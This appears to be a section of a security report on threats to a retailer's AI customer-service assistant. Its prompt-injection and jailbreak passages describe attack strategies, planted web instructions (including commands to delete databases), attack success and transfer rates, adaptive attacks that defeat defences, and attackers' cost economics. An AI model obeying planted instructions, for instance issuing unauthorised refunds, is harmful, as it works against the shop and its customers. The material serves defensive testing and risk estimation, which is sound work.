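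Customer accounts differ because the retailer can't choose its customers' passwords. An attacker who has a list of email addresses and passwords from another company's breach can have a program try each pair at the retailer's login page. If the list covers 10,000 of the retailer's 200,000 customers, and 1% of those use the same password at the retailer, the attacker gets into 100 accounts. One undeserved €50 refund per account would total €5,000. As with administrator accounts, the design fault is that the system accepts a password as sufficient proof of identity and lets a stranger keep guessing. The harm is very different, since one administrator's login may expose every customer's conversations.

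### Where the skill comes from

Any novice could repeat most of these attacks. Sending a request to an open server, using a published key, trying common passwords and running a public exploit each require one simple method that works the same way on every target. The number of attackers matters here because each one can run the whole attack.

Other attacks need one capable author but can then reach more victims without further skilled work. An expert finds a flaw in a framework and publishes an exploit. A programmer builds a relay for stolen keys, and others copy and resell it. Someone takes over a trusted skill, and its next routine update delivers the attack to everyone who has installed the skill.

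Malicious skills fall between the two groups. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which three lines of text could redirect an agent, so a novice can write a crude malicious skill. Air Security's version, which stayed harmless until after the review, took planning and some knowledge of how scanners work.

Very few of these attacks spread by themselves, the way Mirai did when each infected camera searched for others. People install the skills, download the packages and buy the stolen access. Researchers have described how one compromised agent could pass hostile instructions to the next, but Li and colleagues found no documented case involving skills. The retailer has only one agent, so it can deal with this risk later.

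### Ranking the retailer's parts

The ranking below puts harm first, then how easily an attacker can find the weakness and how little skill they need. It assumes that each weakness exists, so an administrator's account with a second login step, for example, would rank lower. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above and don't include how often each attack happens.

| Rank | Part | Ease of discovery | Skill needed | Harm |
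|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund and mail tools that answer strangers | Very easy: a scan | Very low | High: refunds and customers' emails without going through the model |
| 2 | Mail or payment key published by mistake | Easy: an automated search | Very low | High: possibly refunds above the €50 limit |
| 3 | Administrator's account with only a password | Easy: a scan, then guessing | Low | High: every conversation, and the assistant's instructions |
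| 4 | Framework with a known vulnerability | Easy if it faces the internet | Low once an exploit is public | High: the server and the keys on it |
| 5 | The third-party agent skill | No search needed, but the attacker can't choose the shop | Low for a crude skill, higher for taking over a trusted one | High: anything the assistant can do |
| 6 | Customer accounts with reused passwords | Easy with a stolen list | Low | Medium: about €50 an account, plus personal data |
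| 7 | Model server that answers strangers but has no tools | Very easy: a scan | Very low | Low to medium: stolen computing and a slow assistant |

The model server comes last because it has little to steal, even though it may attract the most attempts. An employee can easily rule out the top two entries by checking from a computer outside the shop's network whether the tools respond, and by searching the shop's public code for its own keys.

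The skill is harder to rank. It is fifth because an attacker has to get malicious instructions into the one skill this shop uses, but it is also the only part on the list that the retailer deliberately let in. If the skill fetches its instructions from an outside web page, it belongs at the top, because whoever controls that page could change what the assistant does without touching the retailer's server.

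## Testing a model against copied prompts and planted instructions

Jailbreaks and prompt injections reach the retailer's assistant through the chat window and the inbox, which must stay open to strangers. Patching the server or hiding the keys doesn't stop them, so the retailer needs to know how often they succeed against the model. That rate depends on how many attempts an attacker makes and whether the attacker can revise a text that fails.

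### Why attacks made of text are easy to copy

A jailbreak is ordinary text. Finding a wording that works may take weeks, but anyone can then paste it into a chat window and change the request at the end. The reply usually shows at once whether it worked. A software exploit is harder to reuse because it often breaks when the victim runs a slightly different version of the software, and repairing it takes programming.

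Prompt injection works because many applications put the developer's instructions and outside content into one stretch of natural language, with no reliable way to separate them (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). Attackers write text that makes the two even harder to tell apart. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes three common strategies: imitating a new message from the developer, imitating the model's own reasoning so that the request seems already approved, and pretending that a new session with different rules has begun.

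An attacker only has to plant an instruction in a web page or shared document. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) notes that a single planted text can compromise any agent that processes it, even if the attacker has never heard of the victim. Malicious agent skills spread in much the same way.

### The copier, the repeater and the expert

The retailer should test the model against three kinds of attacker separately. A copier reuses a published prompt and changes only the request. A repeater tries many variations of a prompt, for instance by rewording or translating it, and keeps whichever comes closest to working. An expert studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it.

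The copier fits the definition of a low-skill attacker. The repeater used to need patience and some imagination, but an AI model can now write the variations, so the retailer's threat model should include both the copier and the repeater. It can leave out the expert, but it should cover any successful text an expert publishes, because every copier can then use it.

### Success after many attempts

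The general formula for mass attacks also applies to prompts. If k independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.1% and k is 1,000, that chance is 63%, so an assistant that blocks 99.9% of attacks would probably fail at least once against someone who sent it a thousand of them.

Real attempts are not independent, and some published results show how much difference this makes. Anthropic reports prompt injection success rates by number of attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems. The version in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Gray Swan and its partners selected these attacks because they had worked on several models. For earlier models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan benchmark,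 and VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The last column of the table shows what the formula predicts from the success rate on one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
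| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overestimates every result because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In a separate test of Opus 5 on programming tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 0.56%. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13.

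The same could happen across shops. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success at one shop in ten and no chance at the other nine. The average is still 0.1%, but a thousand attempts at every shop would break into only about 10% of them, rather than the 63% expected if every shop had a 0.1% chance. A shop's owner can't tell from the average which kind of shop they have.

The formula can also understate the risk to the defender. A repeater learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. And once a text works, the attacker will use it again. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models. Some failed the second time, but for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. An attacker might therefore need a thousand attempts to get the first undeserved refund, but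 only about two for each one after that.

The kind of task matters too. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained programming environment, although attempts against the screen-operating agent often succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But a zero in one test doesn't guarantee a zero in the next. In Anthropic's July programming test, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than 4.6, when it used extended thinking. The two programming tests may have used different attackers, so the newer model isn't necessarily weaker.

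Many developers don't publish results in this form. In a comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and that Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. The retailer can't tell from a single score how a model would hold up against a repeater.

### How well attacks transfer between models

Copying an attack is useful only if text that worked on one system also works on another. The best evidence on this comes from two public competitions in which participants attacked AI agents for prize money.

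Gray Swan held the larger competition in March and April 2025, and AISI and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records system. They succeeded over 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts, and did so repeatedly against every model.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives the success rate per session, which is higher, presumably because participants often tried several times in one session. It was 5.7% for attacks through the chat and 27.1% for instructions planted in content that the agent read. For forbidden actions, the category closest to an undeserved refund, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own methods, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough that the retailer should test the inbox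 at least as thoroughly as the chat window.

The researchers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of settings after a single attack per setting, and most failed in nearly all settings after ten. One attack was a template that a copier could reuse by filling in a blank with the harmful request. It worked in 58% of settings on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

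These rates are out of date for the strongest models. Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark built from this competition because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. But a shop that installed an open-weight model in 2025 and never replaced it may still be vulnerable to the old attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues ran the second competition, which tested only planted instructions. In 41 scenarios, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. For an attack to count, the agent had to perform the harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, its final reply also had to show no sign of the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

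The researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model and found that attacks that had broken stronger models transferred much better than those that had broken weaker ones. Of the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. The texts most worth copying are therefore the ones that beat the strongest models, and few of the people who copy them could have written them. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

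The results of both competitions probably overstate how easily a stranger could attack the retailer. Attackers in the second could see the whole conversation before their text arrived and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Participants could also adapt a successful attack for other models during the competition, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

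The retailer is worse off than average in one respect, because its model is open-weight. An attacker can download the same model and practise on it indefinitely without the retailer noticing, although the copy won't have the shop's own instructions and tools. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. If the retailer uses a Qwen model, it should try those 95 first, because they are an obvious starting point for a copier.

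### Instructions planted on public web pages

Competitions show what motivated people can achieve. To find out what instructions people actually plant on the web, Khodayari and colleagues searched a public web archive from October 2025 that covered 1.2 billion addresses. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches because many came from tutorials and articles about it. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan raised the total to 15,387.

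Most of the instructions were copies, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them. The most common template, which told the model to forget its task and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. About 55% of the instructions were meant to make a model produce this kind of garbage. Only 13 were meant to steal information, and 157 were meant to make an agent run a command, such as one that deletes a database. These last two types mainly targeted customer-support agents like the retailer's.

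The instructions found were crude partly because of how they were searched for. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of them openly told the model to abandon its task, but a search for phrases that do this will find little else. It would miss a polite sentence claiming that the shop had already approved a refund, or almost anything written in Romanian.

Google searched the same archive with a similar list of phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the results and had people check them. In April 2026 it reported finding mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and efforts to keep AI agents away. It found no significant use of the more advanced data-stealing methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't say how many it found, so the increase could be a handful of pages or several thousand.

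Many of the people who plant these instructions aren't attackers in the usual sense. In the web archive, website operators had planted about 81% of the instructions, often to protect their content from being copied or to identify bots. Visitors had added only 1.8%, for example in comments. The retailer writes its own help pages and its assistant doesn't browse the web, so these figures are weak evidence about its inbox, where every message comes from someone else.

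Planted text can last a long time. Of the pages that were also in an archive from twelve months earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then. A single snapshot is more likely to catch instructions that stay up for years than ones removed within hours, so the typical lifetime is probably shorter than this figure suggests. Still, an attacker has no reason to take planted text down, and text that fails on today's models may work on a later one.

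To test whether the instructions worked, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models obeyed in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. They obeyed 3.9% of the time when given a page as plain text and 1.1% when given its HTML, the code that describes the page's layout. Small models given plain text obeyed 8% of the time.

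The researchers think this is because most of the instructions were invisible to human readers. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is hidden, for example in white letters on a white background. Converting the page to plain text removes that clue. However, the HTML results look better than they should because the pages were often too long for the model, and about 20% of those runs ended in an error. The retailer should find out how its system converts emails before the assistant reads them, and test hidden text in that converted form.

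The models only had to write summaries, so the study doesn't show how often an agent would perform a harmful action. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it, so a warning in the assistant's reply wouldn't prove that it had refused the refund.

### Why passing a replay test isn't enough

Suppose the retailer collects 500 published attacks and its assistant resists all of them. This suggests that the assistant can resist people who copy published attacks, at least for now, but it provides very little evidence about how the assistant would handle anyone who can change the text.

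Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In their original published evaluations, most of these defences had stopped almost all attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside content to keep the model on its task. Another, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text with special symbols. The success rate of a standard set of fixed attacks was as low as 1%. Nasr and colleagues then used an AI model to suggest changes to an attack and an algorithm to keep the most successful versions. This raised the attack success rate above 95% for both defences. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it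 could do the user's task. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the agent already treated the harmful action as part of that request.

The retailer shouldn't read 95% as a forecast for novices, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and knowledge of how each defence worked. They wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken at all. But the attackers' search was an automated version of what a repeater does. If somebody turns it into an easy tool, the gap between repeaters and experts will shrink.

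A defence that experts can beat may still be worth having if most attackers copy existing prompts. The replay result needs a date because one new publication could make it obsolete. The retailer also must not tune the assistant's instructions until the 500 known attacks fail and then use the same 500 as proof of safety. One of the 12 defences had been tuned on earlier attacks in roughly this way, and new attacks against it succeeded 98% of the time. Keeping 100 of the texts out of the tuning would at least show whether the improvement extends to attacks not used in the tuning.

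### Measuring the retailer's refund tool

For these tests, the retailer needs a copy of its assistant connected to a dummy payment system. An attack succeeds if the assistant issues a refund for an order that doesn't qualify, regardless of its reply. Four measurements describe how much money a mass attacker could take.

The first is success after k attempts, with separate figures for chat and email. A copier might give up after 15 attempts, while a repeater with a script could make 1,000. The retailer should run all k attempts, because estimating the result from the success rate of a single attempt can be badly wrong. If n independent attempts all fail, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, that limit is 0.1%, and at that rate someone who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the 3,000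 attempts are 100 texts repeated 30 times each, they provide good evidence about those 100 texts but little about any others.

Measuring how well attacks transfer requires two tests. The first measures what share of the attacks known to work on other models also work on this assistant. The second retries any successful text from different customer accounts with different orders, to see whether the same text can obtain many refunds or only one.

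The time to block an attack runs from its first success until the text and simple variations of it stop working on every account. The retailer must block the attack itself, because no developer updates the model on its server. If 20 people an hour try a text that works half the time, the retailer loses €500 an hour. The loss would be €1,000 if it blocked the text after two hours and €24,000 if it took two days.

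To learn whether a successful attack can do more harm than the apparent fixed €50, the testers should check whether one conversation can trigger several refunds and whether an email can get the assistant to reveal another customer's order. Limits on the assistant's permissions can reduce this harm even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. For planted text, the harm also depends on how many conversations it reaches. The assistant normally reads an email once, but it may consult a help page hundreds of times a day. If the shop adds customer reviews to its help pages, a stranger could plant an instruction there that affects everyone who asks about the reviewed product.

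The retailer could choose the wrong version of the assistant if it compares two versions by how often a single attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt against version A has a 0.1% chance of finding a text that works, but that text then works half the time on any account, and the retailer takes two days to block it. Against version B, 1% of attempts succeed, ten times the initial rate for version A, but no text works twice. Attackers make 1,000 attempts, then another 960 over the next two days at 20 an hour. Against version A, they have a 63% chance of finding a working text in the first 1,000 attempts, which would then bring them about 480 refunds, for an average loss of roughly €15,000. Against version B, all 1,960 attempts would yield about 20 refunds, or €1,000.

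## Estimating how many attacks will come and what they will cost

The loss estimates of €15,000 and €1,000 for the two versions of the assistant are both based on 1,000 attempted attacks. Whether attackers would try that many times depends largely on whether the attack is profitable. Once the retailer knows roughly when attacking a shop like this one is profitable, it can estimate how many attacks to expect and what they will cost per year.

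### Mass and targeted attacks as businesses

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares the profits from mass and targeted attacks on internet users. A mass attacker's total cost hardly rises with the number of people attacked, whereas a targeted attacker has to spend time on each one. In both cases the profit is N × Y × V − C, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for the attack, V is the average amount taken from each victim and C is the total cost.

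Mass attacks have a far larger N than targeted ones. Herley took a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, and assumed that it cost the same amount to run. For $2,800, someone who spent an hour on each target at the minimum wage could attack 386 people. To earn as much as the spammer, this person would need Y × V to be about 900,000 times as high. Better-written messages can't make up that difference, since personalised phishing emails worked only 4.5 times as often as generic ones (72% against 16%) in an experiment Herley cites. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims with far more to take than most people have, and some way of identifying them from outside.

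*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, uses similar reasoning to explain why most people with poor security come to no harm. A dog's name will occasionally open its owner's bank account. But at one minute per name, finding the names of a million people's dogs would take about eight years of full-time work, and most of the names wouldn't open an account. An attacker who has chosen one victim can look for that person's weakest point, but a mass attacker has to make a profit across all targets together, so many weaknesses that look easy to exploit are unprofitable at scale.

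There are also too few attackers to target everyone individually. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that if there were two billion internet users, even two million attackers would have a thousand users each. Most people and small shops will never face a determined attacker who targets them personally, but they will all face mass attacks, and Herley concludes that everyone has to defend against those.

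### The sums for a mass attack

A mass attack is profitable when the success rate multiplied by the gain from each success exceeds the average cost per target. Suppose an attacker spends $5,000 on tools and $0.002 on each of a million targets, for a total of $7,000, or $0.007 per target. If one attempt in 2,000 succeeds and each success brings in $100, the average gain is $0.05 per target. The attacker has 500 victims and makes a profit of $43,000.

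If all the targets halved the success rate by improving their defences, there would be 250 victims and the profit would fall to $18,000. This would spare 250 targets, but the attacker would still have a strong incentive to continue. The success rate would have to fall to about one in 14,300 for the attack to just break even. Even then, an attacker who had already spent the $5,000 would gain by continuing until the rate fell below one in 50,000, because each further attempt costs only $0.002.

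Raising the cost has a larger effect. An extra 4.3 cents per target would eliminate the $43,000, even if the success rate stayed the same.

The retailer can't do much on its own to change this calculation for the attacker. If it alone halves the success rate of attacks against it, its own risk halves, but the attacker's average success rate over a million targets barely changes, so the attempts continue. Its estimates should therefore treat the number of attempts as mostly outside its control and concentrate on how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

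The invented cost of $0.002 per attempt is realistic for at least one attack on the retailer's customers. In undated conference slides, Overson put the cost of 100,000 attempts to take over customer accounts at under $200, most of it for getting past the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. The slides give success rates of 0.2% to 2% and account values from a couple of dollars to more than $150. At the bottom of both ranges, an attempt earns about $0.004 on average, or twice its cost. Prices may have changed a lot since then, but at the top of both ranges an attempt earns more than $3 on average, so the attacker's costs would have to rise more than a thousandfold to make the attack unprofitable.

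### When tailoring becomes cheap

Targeted attacks are more sensitive to cost. If a tailored attack costs $200 and works 5% of the time, each success takes an average of 20 attempts and costs $4,000, so a victim has to be worth at least that much to the attacker. If AI cuts the cost per attempt to $4 at the same success rate, a victim only has to be worth $80. Everyone worth between $80 and $4,000 then becomes a possible target, even if their own security hasn't changed.

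Choosing victims also becomes easier when attacks cost less. Suppose one person in 10,000 would certainly lose $4,000 to an attack and everyone else would lose nothing. At $200 per attack, the attacker needs one success in 20 to break even. By Herley's formula, that requires a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. At $4 per attack, one success in 1,000 is enough, and the sign need only be ten times as common. For comparison, Herley notes that a mammogram is positive about 14.5 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't. A sign that reliable would be good enough for the attacker at $4 per attack, but far too weak at $200.

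Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that attackers have so far had to choose between breadth and depth, and that large language models (LLMs) could give them both. They also expect attacks on software that few people use. In the million-target example, the attacker needs about 104,000 targets to recover the $5,000, so attacking a program with 10,000 users would lose money. If a model can find a flaw and build the attack for $100, about 2,100 targets are enough. Retailers that have escaped attack because they run unusual shop software may therefore lose that protection.

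Using an LLM to search emails for passwords was still expensive in 2025. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. An LLM found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The conventional search cost $1.50, while the cheapest LLM services cost $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the LLM was the better choice if a password was worth more than $0.40. They had a capable criminal group in mind, so their results apply to novices only if someone packages the method for them.

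Writing a personalised email costs far less, between $0.002 and $0.004 according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026). That would still have been too much for the spam campaign in Herley's example, which earned $0.000008 per email. Making those emails 4.5 times as effective would have added less than $0.00003 each. Paying $0.002 for the same improvement makes sense only if the generic email already earns at least about $0.0006. The million-target attack earns $0.05 per target, so its operator would gain a great deal from personalised messages if they were also 4.5 times as effective there.

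Ransomware could follow the same path. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which an LLM runs each attack for about $0.70. The paper puts average ransom payments in 2025 above $2 million and argues that automation could make much smaller victims profitable. The $0.70 covers only the use of the model. The criminal still has to persuade the victim to pay and collect the money without getting caught.

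Getting the money is often the hardest part, and AI may not make it much easier. Herley explains that because banks can reverse most transfers, thieves with stolen bank passwords need "money mules", who receive a transfer and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice. Other stolen goods have little value even when they are easy to sell. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked computers, or less than 20 cents each.

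The retailer's refunds are a small example of the same problem. A shop normally sends a refund to the card that paid for the order. If the assistant can only do that, a thief in somebody else's account gains nothing from an undeserved refund, though a dishonest customer can still take one. If the assistant can pay a new card or issue store credit, the thief may gain the full €50. The retailer should estimate what each attack is worth to the attacker separately from what it costs the shop, because the two can differ greatly.

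### When being a poor target is no protection

A shop that offers attackers little is safe only if attacking it would cost more than it brings in. When a single flaw exposes every user of a popular product, the attacker pays for the exploit once and can then try it on everybody for almost nothing, so the attack can be profitable even if the average victim is worth very little. Even if most of the shop's data were worthless to a thief, attacking it would still make money if its server provided a few cents' worth of computing.

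An expensive attack on one supplier can have the same result. Air Security's test skill gave the researchers control of more than 26,000 agents. If a criminal spent $20,000 taking over a trusted skill with that reach, the attack would cost about $0.77 per agent. It would harm every shop that used the skill, even though no single shop would have been worth targeting.

The calculations also fail for attackers who get free computing from other people's open servers. They don't apply to hacktivists or people with a grudge either, because these attackers aren't after money. Herley limits the argument to financially motivated crime.

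### SaferAI's model of yearly losses

To estimate losses, the retailer needs to know how many attempts will succeed and what each success will cost. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, several of whom worked at the research organisation SaferAI, published a method that multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. This gives the expected yearly loss across all victims of one type of attack, but a single company can use the same method to estimate its own losses.

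The method divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, such as getting in, running a program and taking the data. An attack has to succeed at every step, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the attacker has completed the previous ones. If 2% of attackers get in, half of those manage to run their program and a fifth of those obtain anything of value, the overall rate is 0.2%. The method counts an attacker who gets in but fails at a later step as harmless, although the victim may have to pay someone to clean up.

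Few of the numbers are on record, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate them. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons and gave new estimates. They did this for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates for a single scenario in which an OC3 criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware.

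For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last stage, Monte Carlo sampling, repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Each time, the program picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values. The results form a range of possible losses, including the rare, very large ones that a single best guess would miss. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates were so lopsided that the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated losses.

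Three scenarios have attackers similar to the retailer's. In the OC1 phishing scenario, an amateur deceives staff by email, for example by posing as a supplier who needs payment. In one OC2 scenario, a professional buys stolen logins, takes data and demands money for it. In the other, the professional breaks in and sells the access to another criminal. With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated losses rose in all three, and OC1 phishing had the largest increase of all nine scenarios. For the data theft, AI increased the number of attacks but did not improve their chance of success.

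The estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Access to AI is unlikely to make those attackers less dangerous, since they could choose not to use it. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts, which sometimes gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than the researchers had used for attacks without it. The narrower ranges left out the largest losses, which lowered the average.

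The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the amount of harm, than about probabilities. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should probably give a wider range, but not all of them did so consistently. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

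Human and simulated experts both rated only one scenario. On that scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than tenfold. The OC1 and OC2 results rest entirely on simulated experts, so they may be too low. They also depend on two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, because the researchers had no suitable test of deception. A model's score on hacking puzzles is a poor guide to how well it writes a fraudulent email, so the phishing result is especially uncertain.

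Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The retailer can still use their multiplication, but it has to supply its own inputs.

### Google DeepMind's measure of attackers' costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measure the attacker's costs instead of the victim's losses. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to require time or expertise. They compare their method to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

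They chose the seven typical kinds of attack in their basket after studying more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They use incident records and interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost an attacker the most. They then test whether an AI model can carry out those stages faster, more reliably, with less expertise or against more targets, and combine the results into a score for how much the model lowers the attacker's costs.

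The bottlenecks matter because AI can be excellent at one stage of an attack without reducing the total cost much. Suppose an attack costs $1,000, with $900 spent on getting into the system and $100 on writing the email. If AI makes the writing 90% cheaper, the total falls by only 9%. If it makes getting in 90% cheaper, the total falls by 81%. Defenders might therefore overreact to impressive test results for writing emails, and they could be in trouble if they ignore results for getting into systems.

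Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That conclusion needs retesting because the model is now far behind the best available, but researchers can repeat the same challenges with newer models and compare the results.

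The retailer can use the cost framework to judge when a new kind of attack on small shops is likely to become profitable, but not to estimate how many people will notice the opportunity or how much the shop will lose. The framework may also describe skilled attackers better than novices, because one of its main sources is a record of how known state-linked and similarly advanced groups from over 20 countries used Gemini. SaferAI's method does estimate losses, but someone must first guess how a fall in cost will affect the number of attackers. If costs fall, the retailer could raise the inputs to SaferAI's method, then multiply them to see whether the change matters.

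### The retailer's own estimate

Suppose 400 attackers a year make 25 attempts each against the shop, and 0.2% of attempts succeed. The 10,000 attempts then lead to 20 successes, which cost €60,000 a year at an average of €3,000 each. All these inputs are invented. An attempt here means one method tried from start to finish, such as running a list of stolen passwords against the login page or sending the assistant a series of prompts. If the retailer counted every password as an attempt, it would have to use a much lower success rate in this estimate.

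The €3,000 is an average and may be far above the usual loss. SaferAI's method includes a standard formula that estimates an average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. If an incident costs at least €100, most likely €500 and at most €15,900, the formula gives an average of €3,000.

| Change | Calculation | Expected loss per year |
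|---|---|---|
| None | 400 × 25 × 0.2% × €3,000 | €60,000 |
| Success rate halved | 400 × 25 × 0.1% × €3,000 | €30,000 |
| Harm limited to €500 per success | 400 × 25 × 0.2% × €500 | €10,000 |
| AI gives twice as many attackers, 1.5 times the attempts and 1.3 times the success rate | 800 × 37.5 × 0.26% × €3,000 | €234,000 |
| The same AI uplift, with harm limited to €500 | 800 × 37.5 × 0.26% × €500 | €39,000 |

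The €10,000 figure is slightly too high, because some incidents would cost less than €500 anyway. Limiting the harm saves more than halving the success rate does. On these figures, with the limit in place, the retailer would lose less to attackers with AI than it now loses to attackers without AI.

The uplift multiplies the loss by 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 3.9. The result may be too high, because people who start attacking only once AI makes it easy are probably less skilled than existing attackers. It may be too low if attackers learn to do more damage each time, because the calculation keeps the harm fixed at €3,000.

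A more basic problem is that nobody knows the inputs accurately. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they would partly cancel out and the result would be uncertain by a factor of about nine rather than 81. The yearly loss could then be anywhere from about €7,000 to €540,000. If the inputs are middle estimates rather than averages, the average loss is also higher than their product, because high values raise the average more than low values reduce it. For errors of this size, it would be about €112,000, assuming that each input follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative.

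The comparisons are more reliable than the totals. If there are 40 attackers instead of 400, every loss in the table falls by 90%, but limiting the harm to €500 still removes five-sixths of the loss. The retailer can therefore choose between two measures with some confidence even if it has little idea how many people are attacking it. It needs the total to decide how much to spend. Its own logs can help by showing roughly how many attempts arrive in a year, and it doesn't matter much for this calculation whether they come from 400 people or from 40 who try ten times as often.

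### Whether more attempts mean more break-ins

The table assumes that tripling the number of attempts triples the number of successes, before any improvement in the success rate. This is often wrong for simple mass attacks. Lohn (2026) notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that when a worm or botnet attacks one target many times, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed.

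Lohn considers what would happen if AI made every attempt different. If a system has ten independent defences and each one fails half the time, about one attempt in 1,024 gets past all ten. Adding an eleventh defence would halve the success rate, enough to offset twice as many attempts, and adding ten instead would offset a thousandfold increase. But the defences have to be independent. If a stolen administrator password can switch off five of them, those five count as one.

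Attackers who learn are much harder to stop, and they are a far bigger problem than even a large increase in the number of attempts. If each of ten defences fails one time in 20, an attacker who has to beat all ten in a single attempt would need about ten trillion tries on average. In Lohn's model of a learning attacker, a defence stays broken once the attacker has found a way past it, so the attacker gets past all ten after only about 190 failed tries.

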